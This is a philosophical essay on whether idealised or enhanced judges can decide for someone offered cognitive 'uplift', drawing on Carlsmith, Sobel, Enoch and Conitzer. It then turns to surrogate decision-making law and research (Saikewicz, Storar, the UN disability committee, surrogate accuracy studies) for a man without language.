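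Carlsmith explains why it is hard to tell the difference in a human being. He imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in one particular place in its design. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the instruction had not changed, but they would not need to consult the improved Clippy to learn what it valued, because they could just read the instruction. Humans have no separate place where their values are written. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and the point of idealising them is to work out a clear set of values. So we cannot hold Ines's values fixed while we enlarge her mind, because we don't yet know exactly what they are.

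Idealisations that add little or no capacity avoid the problem. Telling the woman with the petrol what is in the glass doesn't make her any cleverer. Brandt's vivid reminders leave Ines with the mind she has, and so does Frankfurt's test of which desires she approves of. Extrapolated volition also avoids the problem if the extrapolation is short enough that she could soon follow the reasons. These last three lead her to refuse, while Sidgwick's formula and Railton's adviser, which need an enlarged mind, favour accepting. This is the pattern we would expect if the added capacities determined the verdict, but they are not the whole explanation, because Railton's adviser gives up her ideal of contentment after learning its history, which an ordinary mind could also learn.

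Lewis's account requires a judge who is fully acquainted with uplifted life, yet it led to a refusal because Ines's wish about her own desires persisted after that acquaintance. The account therefore offers some protection, but only if uplift leaves such wishes unchanged. Railton can reply that his adviser merely detects what is good for Ines. If he is right, enlarging the adviser's mind cannot make uplift good for her, but it might still bias the adviser's judgment of whether it is.

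The severity of the problem also depends on what Ines is being offered. A judge does not need to live longer herself to decide about fifty more healthy years, but she may need greater reasoning ability or a wider range of emotions to decide whether Ines should have them.

Advice deserves more trust when the judge recommends a condition other than her own. If an idealised Ines with all the new powers told the ordinary Ines to refuse them, nobody could attribute the advice to fondness for her powers. The same would be true if a well-informed Ines with an ordinary mind and a love of contentment chose to accept, since uplift could not yet have changed her preferences. Ines's case is difficult because each judge recommends her own condition.

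### Why improve the judge at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" raised a more basic objection, aimed mainly at subjectivism, the view that things are good for people because they desire them. Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) sets out the objection as a dilemma. If actual desires decide what is good for someone, the theory gives absurd results, such as that drinking petrol is good for a woman who wants to drink it. If idealised desires decide, the results are better, but the subjectivist has to explain why those desires have authority. The subjectivist cannot answer that they track a person's good more accurately, as a watch with a new battery tracks the time, because subjectivism holds that there is no good independent of the person's desires to track.

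Enoch considers whether a theorist could defend idealisation by its results. He replies that many different theories could match our judgements about what is good for people, so a theory needs other support. His reply is especially strong in the case of uplift, because we don't already know whether Ines should have a mind a thousand times faster. We do know that the woman shouldn't drink the petrol, so we can adjust the idealisation until the theory gives that answer.

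Lewis defended idealisation by pointing out that when people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they ordinarily try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to find. He concedes that a theorist might admit that this belief is false and propose a revised idea of value that keeps most of the practice. Sobel notes that many leading defenders of idealisation, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so the concession considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion.

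Sobel's own answer is that idealisation gives a person an accurate view of the option. Someone who has never tried pineapple may not want it, even though she would love the taste. Experts testing which ice cream people like best make sure the tasters are equally hungry and have clean palates, and they vary the order of the flavours. They can take these precautions without knowing which flavour will win, because they aim only to give each taster a true impression of each one. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not really a desire for the thing itself.

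This is a good answer for ice cream, and it gives us a reason to tell Ines the truth about uplifted people's friendships. But nobody running a taste test would give the tasters new tongues, because the results would then show what they liked with those tongues. Ines may need a comparable change to get an accurate impression of uplifted life. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate view. The justification also seems to fail when a person can get that view only by being changed.

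The uplifted Ines will have the new tongue, so a complete forecast of the option would include its pleasures. But someone still has to decide how much those pleasures matter, and the need for an accurate forecast is no reason to leave that decision to the uplifted Ines.

Sobel also denies that actual desires have a better claim to authority. A good can suit someone who does not yet want it. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd to avoid asking because the answer might produce a desire that felt alien.

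Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he returns to the point that theorists who base value on our responses usually count only some of our actual responses. The example of colour suggests that this need not be arbitrary. Being red may be nothing more than looking red to people, yet we ignore how a coat looks under a yellow street lamp, where people confuse colours they can easily tell apart in daylight. But when we choose daylight as the standard, we mean how the coat looks to ordinary human eyes, not how it would look to people who could see ultraviolet.

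The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. In a talk at the University of Michigan, he argued that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Suppose that Ines wants to move to the coast whenever she is drunk. We might ignore that wish when working out what she values now, but we need an enhanced judge only for the separate task of predicting what she would value after a great change.

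### Galaxy Joe and the enlarged dog

Galaxy Joe, the vastly enlarged self that Carlsmith imagines, illustrates how strange such a judge could be. He shows Carlsmith an ideal world in which light bounces in complex patterns between tiny, mirror-like machines that are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz, but admits that it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

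By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. His agreement would not show whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has stopped caring about what Carlsmith cares about. One test is whether the process could have convinced him of anything. If it could, the fact that he was convinced is little evidence that galaxy Joe is right. Carlsmith thinks the test is imperfect. People would have become just as attached to a different home town or family, and we don't dismiss their actual attachments as brainwashing. Some ideas might also take over a person's mind because of their particular content, so a process could pass the test and still be dangerous.

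Carlsmith then considers animals. With enough enhancement, we could turn a dog or an ant into a creature with a galaxy-sized brain, but it seems strange to give this creature much authority over what the original animal values. Someone deciding whether to put down their dog would hardly think they had to obey an enhanced version of the dog. Carlsmith asks what, if anything, makes humans different.

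The enlarged Fido might still usefully tell us things about his earlier life, such as that car journeys terrified him, which his owner had never noticed. We could trust his account of what Fido's life was like without trusting his view of what Fido should become. The same goes for an uplifted Ines, who could report that her ordinary self was lonelier than she admitted.

Unlike Fido, Ines already reflects on her desires, asks for advice and sometimes accepts correction, so she has standards for deciding whether to trust an adviser. But she can apply those standards only to advisers whose reasons she can at least partly assess, and she is little better able than Fido to check the reasoning of a mind the size of a galaxy.

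### What squirrels and ants would want

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, is more willing to idealise animals' preferences. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and had thought much longer. Moret would extend this to every being that can feel, including squirrels. The AI would build detailed models of the squirrels' minds, improve the models and act on the resulting preferences, without enhancing the squirrels themselves.

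Moret admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but he argues that a squirrel's inability to reflect is no reason to leave it out, since humans cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either. He is confident, though, that the extrapolated volitions of suffering animals would strongly oppose their suffering. This is the most reliable part of the extrapolation, and we could have predicted it by watching ordinary squirrels struggle to get away from what hurts them.

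The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that extrapolating human wishes would mean replacing ourselves with an enhanced version of humanity. He argues that present humanity (H₀) would not accept a quick replacement of its values by those of the extrapolated version (H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀). Moret replies that only the models would change, and that their ethical views would be better informed and better justified than ours. The first point answers the fear that people would cease to exist. But anyone who doubts the models' authority will question whether their views would be better justified. Moret does not claim that the process would find the moral truth if there is one, so he needs another standard for calling the new views better.

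Conitzer, a computer scientist, is less hopeful in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He considers whether people could usefully instruct a superintelligent AI by comparing them to ants instructing humans. In one of his imagined memoirs, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to decide what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council has given up asking the ants and interprets their behaviour instead. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed, and an engineer helps build the spaceships.

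Conitzer doubts that the question before the Council is meaningful, because ants who understood space travel would have to be different from actual ants. If the Council simply decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying more on its own view of what is good for ants than on anything the ants want.

He sets enhancement aside with his "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption, so his Council never consults an uplifted ant. If it did, she might say that she adored space travel. The Council would no longer need to interpret ants' behaviour, but it would have to decide whether she had the authority to speak for ordinary ants or had become the kind of creature that adores space travel. Ines's friends have an easier task, because they can ask her what she means and she can argue with them.

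### An adviser who thinks Ines would be better off dead

A harsher worry comes from Sobel's 1994 criticism of full information theories. Many people dread severe brain damage, and some think they would rather die than live with it. An adviser with vast powers might see Ines's ordinary life in the same way, since returning to it would mean losing nearly everything the adviser valued. If we asked the adviser what she would want in Ines's place, she might say she would want to die. Railton's definition would then imply that death is good for Ines, even though she is healthy and contented.

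The adviser would be confusing the loss of a capacity with never having had it. A rich man might find it unbearable to lose his fortune and live on a teacher's salary, but he would be foolish to conclude that teachers are better off dead. Ines has not lost anything, so she doesn't feel the grief the adviser imagines. We could therefore ask the adviser to imagine her life as it feels to someone who has known nothing else.

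This helps only if the adviser can do it, and Railton admits that his improved self may be unable to put its own desires aside. If the adviser forgot her powers to imagine Ines's life, she might also lose the knowledge that qualified her to advise. And if she succeeded and still recommended death, most of us would conclude that something had gone wrong with her. We would then be relying on our own view of Ines's good, and a theory that defines Ines's good as whatever the adviser recommends does not allow that.

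### Keeping the judge close to Ines

One reply is to require the adviser to care about Ines as she is. People who love dogs would hate to become dogs, but they don't think a healthy dog would be better off dead because it can't read. They judge its life by its walks, meals and company. A caring adviser could similarly judge Ines's life by her friendships and peaceful evenings.

Shemmer's criticism of benevolent advisers suggests that defining Ines's good by an adviser whose task is to promote her good would be circular. We could avoid the circle by asking the adviser to care about whatever Ines cares about. But Ines cares about being content with what she has, so this adviser would probably tell her to decline. If the adviser instead cared about what Ines would care about after great improvement, we would return to the case of galaxy Joe. The requirement protects Ines from an adviser who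 despises her life, but it does not settle how far to improve the adviser.

We could instead improve the judge only as far as Ines could follow, but that limit might do harm, as it does to Conitzer's ants. In another memoir, humans may study whatever they like but may act only in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans lead infected ants away from the colony, but many colonies collapse because the humans may not develop an antifungal, which no ant could understand.

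The ants lose so much because the limit applies to the means. They can't understand an antifungal, but they behave as if they would rather live. Few patients can explain how an anaesthetic works, but they have good reason to accept one because they know what it is for. So a better limit would allow any means, as long as Ines could recognise the result as something she cared about. It would let her accept a cure for dementia that no human understood, but would exclude an art that no human could picture. Excluding that art may be a loss, but an enhanced judge has the weakest claim to speak for her about goods of that kind.

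Another possibility is to protect whatever Ines holds most dear and let the adviser reconsider the rest. Conitzer describes humans who treat the Ant Hill as sacred. They use whole planets to defend the ants but won't take any into space, because that would mean altering the hill. He wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if it meant living in slightly different hills. Protecting Ines's ideal of contentment could have a similar drawback, since she might have been happy with a slightly different version of it.

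### Small steps

A reader who replied to Carlsmith suggested taking "baby steps" rather than jumping to a godlike judge. A person could improve a little, and the improved self could then decide whether and how to improve further. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable form of idealisation. People already do something similar. Ines, for example, may decide at midnight to sleep before answering a difficult letter, and decide in the morning that she needs a week.

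Suppose we could measure enhancement in levels, with Ines starting at level 0. Each self approves of anything up to two levels above its own, is unsure about the next two, and rejects anything higher. So Ines approves of levels 1 and 2, is unsure about 3 and 4, and rejects everything above 4.

If she moves to level 2, she will approve of level 4. At level 4, she will approve of level 6, which she would have rejected at the start. Two more steps will take her to level 10. She will approve of each step before she takes it, but she won't approve of level 10 until she reaches level 8. At levels 0, 2 and 4 she would reject it, and at level 6 she would be unsure about it.

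Approving each step is therefore not the same as approving the whole change. Whether this matters depends on why Ines first rejected the higher levels, which the numbers don't show. Many six-year-olds find kissing disgusting, and nobody holds them to that opinion when they grow up. If Ines rejected level 6 only because she couldn't picture it, her later approval may correct a judgment she made in ignorance. But if she rejected it because it would end her ideal of contentment, the steps may have worn that ideal away without anyone arguing against it.

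The order of the steps can also favour one side of a person. The reader who proposed them acknowledged that people have conflicting desires, and that different ways of improving someone could change the balance between those desires. If Ines first became more curious, her curiosity would have more influence over the second step, and might have still more over the third. The reader also expected the method to lose much of its value after a few steps, because by then it would have fixed the most obvious faults and the hard question of which improvements are best would remain.

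### Where the steps should stop

The example can be used to compare several rules for stopping.

| Rule | Level Ines reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each self approves the next step | 10 | Earlier objections lose all force |
| The first self has a veto | 4 | It protects her mistakes as well as her values |
| Each self can go back | 10 | The changed self may not want to |
| Each self pauses before going on | 10, unless a settled self wants no more | It cannot reveal a lasting change of values |

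If only a firm rejection counts, the veto stops Ines at level 4, since she was unsure about that level. The veto protects her ideal of contentment, but it would also protect a false belief, such as her belief about friendship. We could reduce this problem by letting her reconsider the veto before she changes, in light of anything she can understand at level 0. But Ines at level 4 is also a capable adult, and if she asks for level 6, it seems unfair to refuse because of what she wanted years ago.

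Being able to reverse the enhancement protects Ines from changes she comes to regret, but at level 10 she would probably want to stay there. A trial whose effects wore off would protect her more, because she would make the next decision at level 0.

A pause gives the novelty time to wear off. Suppose that each self wants two more levels after a month but only one more after five years. With monthly decisions, Ines would reach level 10 in five steps and five months. With five-year pauses, she would still reach it, but in ten steps and fifty years. The pause changes where she ends up only if some self wants no more once the novelty has worn off. If that happened at level 6, it would suggest that her earlier selves had wanted more partly out of excitement.

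We could also let recent selves block a step. If the current self and the one before it both had a veto, Ines would still reach level 10, because each would be at worst unsure about the next step. If the last three selves had a veto, the Ines at level 0 would block the move from level 4 to level 6. But Ines could avoid that veto by moving one level at a time, because the last three selves would then be too close together for any of them to object. So a rule that counts selves gives little protection against very small steps.

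Permission is different from ideal preference. The Ines at level 4 can permit others to take her to level 6, and pauses would make her permission more trustworthy, but it does not show that the first Ines would ideally have wanted level 6. That would require evidence that the first Ines would have dropped her objection for reasons she could follow, which a chain of approvals does not provide. The first self's veto is therefore too strict as a rule about what later selves may do, but it is a better guide to what the first Ines wanted.

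### Choosing instead of discovering

Carlsmith concludes that an idealised self cannot make the decision on a person's behalf. He thinks that people who use idealised selves as a standard often mistakenly treat the right answer as something that already exists for them to find. He imagines believing that he should do whatever he would do with full information, and then receiving full information. When he asks himself what he would do in that situation, he realises that he is already in it and has no answer until he makes up his mind.

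Carlsmith writes that "your counterfactual self does not bind you", and holds that a person could reject their idealised self even if every idealisation procedure led to the same one. A friend told him he was disturbed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks the friend could disown that self, along with the parts of him that would produce it.

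He still finds imagined advisers useful. He sometimes pictures a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and see how different choices turn out. The ghost is not much cleverer than he is, and he trusts it more for that reason. When he imagines the ghost making copies of itself, founding a civilisation and building enormous minds, he defers to the ghosts at first and then grows less confident. Deciding whether they have gone wrong seems to him more like making a choice than discovering a fact.

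On this view, Ines can listen to an uplifted adviser without having to obey. If she is torn between contentment and curiosity, there may be no further fact about which matters more to her, and by choosing one she partly creates the values she will live by. She can still be mistaken about other things, such as whether petrol is good to drink or whether uplifted people keep their friends, because her choice doesn't determine the answers.

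One might object that such a choice is arbitrary, and that Ines might as well toss a coin. Carlsmith replies that people picking between two identical things do not care which they get, whereas Ines would care. He admits that he has not fully worked out his view. His reply is incomplete because people can care a great deal about a choice without having a reason to choose one option over the other. His view is most convincing when Ines has good reasons on both sides that do not settle the matter, and less convincing if she simply ignores her reasons.

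The process of working out an idealised preference can also be right or wrong in itself. Carlsmith stipulates that nothing his imagined ghost does matters morally, but researchers who built detailed models of Ines could not stipulate this. Suppose they had ten copies of her reflect for a thousand years each. If the copies were conscious, the researchers would have created ten thousand years of experience to answer one question, and much of it might be lonely or frightening. Moret warns that an AI might create vast numbers of suffering minds in simulations it ran for research.

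If the researchers had mistreated the copies, such as by frightening or isolating them, the copies' conclusion could also be poor evidence of what Ines wanted, just as a confession under torture is poor evidence of guilt. Ines might not want anyone to build copies of her at all, even to find out what she would ideally want, and her friends would have to consider that wish before they began.

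## Deciding for people who have never been able to choose

Ines can tell her friends whether she wants anyone to build copies of her mind. Tomas has never had language, so he cannot tell anyone what he wants, and he has never formed a view about uplift that a copy could reproduce. Other people will have to decide for him. Doctors and judges already use several standards to make serious decisions for people in his position.

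### Substituted judgement and best interests

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock rank three standards for making decisions on behalf of patients who can't decide for themselves. If patients left clear instructions while they were competent, others should follow those instructions. If there are no instructions but others know enough about the patient's values, they should use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able. Otherwise, they should use the best interests standard, which means choosing what would be best for the patient's overall well-being.

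*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper, divides substituted judgement into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had the capacity. The claim is that others should act on the answer, which arguably respects the autonomy the patient used to have. A daughter can answer the question about a father with dementia if he spent years refusing pills and admiring people who died at home. Tomas never had such autonomy. His sister knows that he loves drumming and hates needles, but to work out what he would say about uplift, she would have to imagine him understanding risk and the distant future, then decide what he would value once he did, with no evidence from his past to guide her.

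### Joseph Saikewicz

In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied substituted judgement to a man who had never been able to choose for himself. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a mental age of about two years and eight months, and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He communicated by gestures and grunts and could not tell his carers whether he was in pain.

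In April 1976, doctors found that he had an acute leukaemia that is always fatal. Chemotherapy would give him a 30 to 40% chance of remission, which would probably last two to thirteen months. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain. The drugs would make him very ill, and staff would probably have to restrain him while a drip ran for 12 or 24 hours a day for up to five days.

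Most people who can choose accept chemotherapy in these circumstances, but a probate judge ordered that Saikewicz should not have it, and the higher court agreed. It held that the decision should be the one he would make if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". Other patients know why they are suffering, and hope makes it tolerable. The judges thought that, for a fair comparison, one would have to ask how many people would accept chemotherapy if they knew only that something strange and painful would happen to them in an unfamiliar place, possibly under restraint, for benefits they could not understand. They firmly rejected the idea that his life was worth less because of his disability.

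The imagined competent Saikewicz resembles Railton's adviser, who understands everything but asks what to want in the actual person's condition. He knows what leukaemia is, but he has to choose for the actual Saikewicz, who will never understand it. The fact that he could cope with chemotherapy himself therefore doesn't count in favour of the treatment.

But he also needs attitudes to pain, risk and a few extra months of life, and it is unclear where he would get them. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court cited a legal scholar, Professor Robertson, who held that substituted judgement does not permit anyone to invent a patient's preferences. When the patient's preferences are unknown, Robertson would use those of a reasonable, competent person in the patient's situation. But the patient never had those preferences either. The court insisted that its aim was to find the wants and needs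 of this particular man, and his likely terror was a fact about him. The rest of its reasoning is hard to distinguish from a careful judgement of his best interests.

The judges could treat Saikewicz's incompetence as permanent because chemotherapy would not change it, but uplift would end Tomas's. The test was not designed to determine whether the imagined competent Tomas should take this change into account. If he has to assume that he will never understand, he will see only months of frightening treatment, but if he may consider the result, he will also see that an explanation will follow.

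### John Storar

Four years later, in *Eichner v. Dillon* (1981), the New York Court of Appeals decided the cases of two very different patients together. One was Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who had suffered severe brain damage during an operation and was in a permanent vegetative state. In 1976, when his community discussed Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman on a respirator whose parents wanted it removed, Fox had said that he would not want any of this "extraordinary business" for himself. He said something similar a couple of months before his last stay in hospital. The court found this evidence clear and convincing, and held that his respirator could be removed.

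John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months, and was dying of bladder cancer. He was losing blood and needed a transfusion every 8 to 15 days. His mother, who visited him almost daily, asked the doctors to stop. He disliked the transfusions and tried to avoid them, so she believed he would want them to end.

The majority thought it unrealistic to ask what Storar would want if he were competent. An expert witness had compared this to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Supposing that it snowed all summer leaves too much else about the year undecided, and supposing that Storar were competent leaves too much undecided about him. He would have grown up outside an institution, with other friends and perhaps a job and a religion. Many different men would fit that description, and they would disagree about transfusions.

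The majority instead treated him like an infant, whose parents may not refuse lifesaving treatment. After a transfusion he had the energy to feed himself, go for walks, run, and steal cigarette butts, which he tried to eat. The judges concluded that the transfusions should have continued, although he had died by then.

Judge Jones dissented, citing findings that staff had recently had to tie down Storar's arm, that he now seldom left his room, and that the transfusions neither cured him nor eased his pain. Jones would have let the mother's decision stand, partly because she had learned over her son's lifetime to sense what he needed. The judges still disagreed about what to do for Storar, even though the court had set aside the question of what he would want if he were competent.

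The two courts disagreed about substituted judgement, but a judge who considered only each patient's best interests could have reached both results. Chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz much sicker for a small chance of a few more months, while the transfusions restored Storar to something like his usual self.

### Interpreting a person's will

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* rejects the best-interests standard for adults. It interprets Article 12 of the UN disability convention, which guarantees equal recognition before the law. The Committee holds that all adults have legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and act on them, however poor their decision-making skills. In its view, states should therefore stop appointing others to decide for people and instead help them make their own decisions, for example by developing unusual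 methods of communication for those who don't use words.

If supporters make significant efforts and still cannot determine what a person wants, they must use the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Tomas's sister would infer his preferences from his actual behaviour, without having to imagine a competent Tomas. She would consider what he reaches for, what calms him, and whom he follows from room to room.

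Critics think the Committee asks too much. The psychiatrist George Szmukler, whom *Best interests, benefit, will and preference* quotes, calls its position "absolutist" and dramatically at odds with centuries of legal practice. A small correction made the position even stricter. The 2014 text described substitute decision-making as a system in which the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and decisions rest on objective best interests. The United Nations (2018) changed that "and" to "or", so a guardian whom a court appoints against someone's will now fits the description even if the guardian follows that person's preferences. The Committee has not softened its position since. According to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it expressed concern that year about the large numbers of disabled people under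 guardianship in Finland.

In practice the gap can be narrower. England's Mental Capacity Act keeps the best-interests standard but, as *Freedom isn’t free* explains, includes in it the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* accepts that this shows more respect for the individual than earlier versions of the standard did, but says it still falls short of what the Committee requires. Under either approach, Tomas's sister would start with what he likes, but the two would differ if he resisted a treatment that would clearly help him. Best interests could justify giving it to him anyway, whereas under the Committee's approach his supporters would have to show that, on the best interpretation, he wanted it.

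*Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* (Skowron, 2019) argues that "best" should describe the process of interpretation, which has to respect the person's rights as well as the truth. Accuracy alone is not enough, because interpreting people can change them. If Tomas's sister brings him several instruments to find out which he prefers, he may develop a passion for the cello that he did not have that morning. Skowron accepts that some influences, such as offering new options, may be fine, while others, such as undermining someone's confidence, are not. A standard of accuracy cannot distinguish them, since an interpreter who had worn someone down could describe the resulting preferences perfectly.

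### How well relatives predict

Relatives have an easier task when they can draw on the patient's past, but they still make many mistakes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by Shalowitz and colleagues, reviewed 16 studies. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios where they could no longer decide, and separately asked their surrogates, usually relatives, to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers.

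The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. The 68% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because if 70% of patients refused a treatment, someone who had never met them could do better by predicting that every patient would refuse.

Newer work is also discouraging. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites evidence that discussing the patient's wishes makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but doesn't clearly make them more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates also predicted patients' life-story narratives poorly. It cites a study in which 78% of surrogates had focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's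 preferences, so some may not have been trying to predict the patient's choice.

This evidence doesn't measure how well a relative could predict someone's answer to an offer of uplift. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment to save or sustain life. A wife may know that her husband dreads being kept alive by machines, but not whether he would want a memory a thousand times better. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found surrogates less accurate about living with physical or cognitive impairment than about death. The study was small, with only 22 comparisons in each scenario, but it is relevant because uplift also means living with altered abilities.

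These studies also count a surrogate as right when the surrogate's prediction matches the patient's actual answer. But that answer might be mistaken about what the patient would ideally want. If a surrogate correctly predicted that Ines would refuse uplift, the prediction would reflect her false belief about friendship as well as her ideal of contentment.

### Predicting by computer

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model might predict what an incapacitated patient would want as well as relatives do. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences, then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate the patient's preferences. Critics objected that this would treat patients as typical members of a group instead of considering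 their own reasons.

In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a more individual version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on material by or about the patient. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they liken it to a "digital psychological twin" but still describe it as unbuilt, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the surrogates' 68%.

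*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 criticism, uses the proposers' abbreviation for the personalised predictor. One way to develop the dilemma in its title is to ask what the patient wrote. If a man's messages say plainly that he would refuse a ventilator, his family can read them without a predictor. If they are all about football, a confident prediction might reflect what other football fans think more than what he thinks. These two cases don't support a general objection, because a pattern across ten thousand messages could be real but too faint for a relative to notice.

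Tomas has written no messages. The statistical model could use his age and sex, but it would have been trained on data from people who could answer a survey, and the most important difference between him and them is that he can't. A computer that recognised his moods from his movements might be more useful, since it could help his carers respond to him now without guessing what he would say if he could speak.

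### Children and the open future

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Children cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, so adults have to save these for them. Adults can violate such a right before the child is able to use it. For example, cutting off a baby's legs would already violate its right to walk down the street later, even though it cannot walk yet.

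This favours delaying uplift when a treatment works as well at eighteen as at four. But suppose that a new musical sense would develop only in children who began treatment before the age of six. Waiting would then rule out ever having that sense, while starting would rule out growing up with ordinary hearing and being satisfied by it. Comparing how many options each choice leaves open does not help much, since nobody knows how to count them.

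A more useful question is which choice would leave the eighteen-year-old freer to change course. As with Ines, longer health would be easier to give up later than a greatly enhanced mind. Feinberg's right to an open future therefore supports treating health early and, in most cases, waiting to enhance the mind. When a chance is about to disappear, that right can't settle the matter, so parents have to consider what would be good for the child.

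There is less reason to wait when a child has a disability like Tomas's, because the child would not become able to decide by growing older. Keeping such a child's future open is a reason to provide ordinary speech and understanding as early as possible. It is no similar reason to enhance the child beyond that, because the child could then grow up and decide about further enhancement.

Parents who know a disability well do not all want to remove it. Angela Inglis and colleagues (2014) surveyed about a hundred Canadian parents of people with Down syndrome. If a cure existed, 41% said they would use it for their child, 27% said they would not, and 32% were unsure. Yet 61% were positive about the idea of reversing the intellectual disability, so some parents who liked the idea would not commit to a cure for their own child. Those who favoured a cure most often hoped it would make their child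 more independent. The answers are evidence that a loving parent can reasonably hesitate even over changes within the normal human range. They are weaker evidence of what the children wanted, and many people with Down syndrome could have answered for themselves.

### What each standard says about Tomas

Suppose Tomas is forty and lives with his sister. He enjoys drumming and company, and panics when anyone holds him still. Doctors can give him a daily syrup that would add fifty healthy years to his life. They can also give him injections, which would bring him ordinary speech and understanding after six months, or a mind far beyond the human range after two years.

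| Standard | Fifty more healthy years | Ordinary speech and understanding | A mind far beyond the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgement from past values | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| The test in Saikewicz | Accept | Accept if he may count on understanding later, otherwise probably decline | No reliable answer |
| Best interests | Accept | Probably accept | Uncertain |
| Best interpretation of his will and preferences | Accept while he willingly takes the syrup | Go slowly, and stop if he keeps resisting | Nothing he does supports it yet |

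A longer healthy life is the easiest case because it would give Tomas more of what he already enjoys. But his sister will probably die long before him, and fifty years without anyone who understood his gestures might not be a benefit. Whoever accepts the syrup for him should also arrange for other people to get to know him well.

Someone can support giving Tomas ordinary speech without thinking his present life is bad. Outsiders often underestimate such lives, as research on the disability paradox suggests. With speech, he could say where it hurt, report a carer who hit him, and choose whom to live with. These are large gains by most accounts of a person's good. But he would have to go through six months of injections he cannot understand, and he might lose pleasures he has now. His sister could make the injections less frightening by having a familiar nurse give them at home while he drums.

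Enhancing Tomas's mind far beyond the human range would add less to his safety and independence, since he would already have gained most of that from ordinary speech. The decision can also wait, because once he had ordinary understanding, he could make it himself.

### Raising his capacities in order to ask him

One proposal is to raise Tomas's capacities only until he can say whether he wants them raised further, and then ask him. Neither court had to consider this, so what follows is analysis rather than a summary of an established position.

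Treating Tomas "only until he can answer" could be a small change or a large one, depending on the question. He may already be able to choose between two biscuits. To answer an offer of uplift, he would need to understand that the change might be permanent and might alter what he cares about, and to weigh this against staying as he was. That is close to the understanding of an ordinary adult, so the proposal requires almost all of the treatment for speech and understanding before anyone can ask him whether he wants uplift.

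His carers should first try methods that leave his mind as it is, such as pictures, objects or a switch he can press. They would have to make sure any answers were his own. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand over a keyboard, and many families believed this method had revealed hidden intelligence. When researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, the typed answers described what the helper had seen.

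If these methods failed but the treatment succeeded, the answer would come from a speaking Tomas who had not existed before. His answer about further uplift would have the same authority as Ines's refusal, because he would be a capable adult deciding about his own future. But it would not show that the wordless Tomas had wanted further uplift, or even that he had wanted to speak.

The speaking Tomas would probably be glad of the first treatment but, as with the pod people, his gladness would not show that giving it had been right. In the passage that the Massachusetts judges cited, Robertson suggested a better test, which is whether a patient who became competent could agree that others had treated him fairly. He could agree even if they had misjudged his preferences, provided they had good reason for their decision. Tomas might ask his sister why she let people inject him for six months.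 "I knew you'd thank me" would be a poor answer. She could say that he had been unable to tell anyone when he was in pain, that he had always tried to join in when people sang, and that she had stopped the injections whenever he panicked.

Like the enlarged dog Fido, he might also be able to report on his earlier life, for instance by explaining that he used to scream in the dining room because the lights hummed. But he would be describing experiences he had no words for at the time, and he might misremember them.

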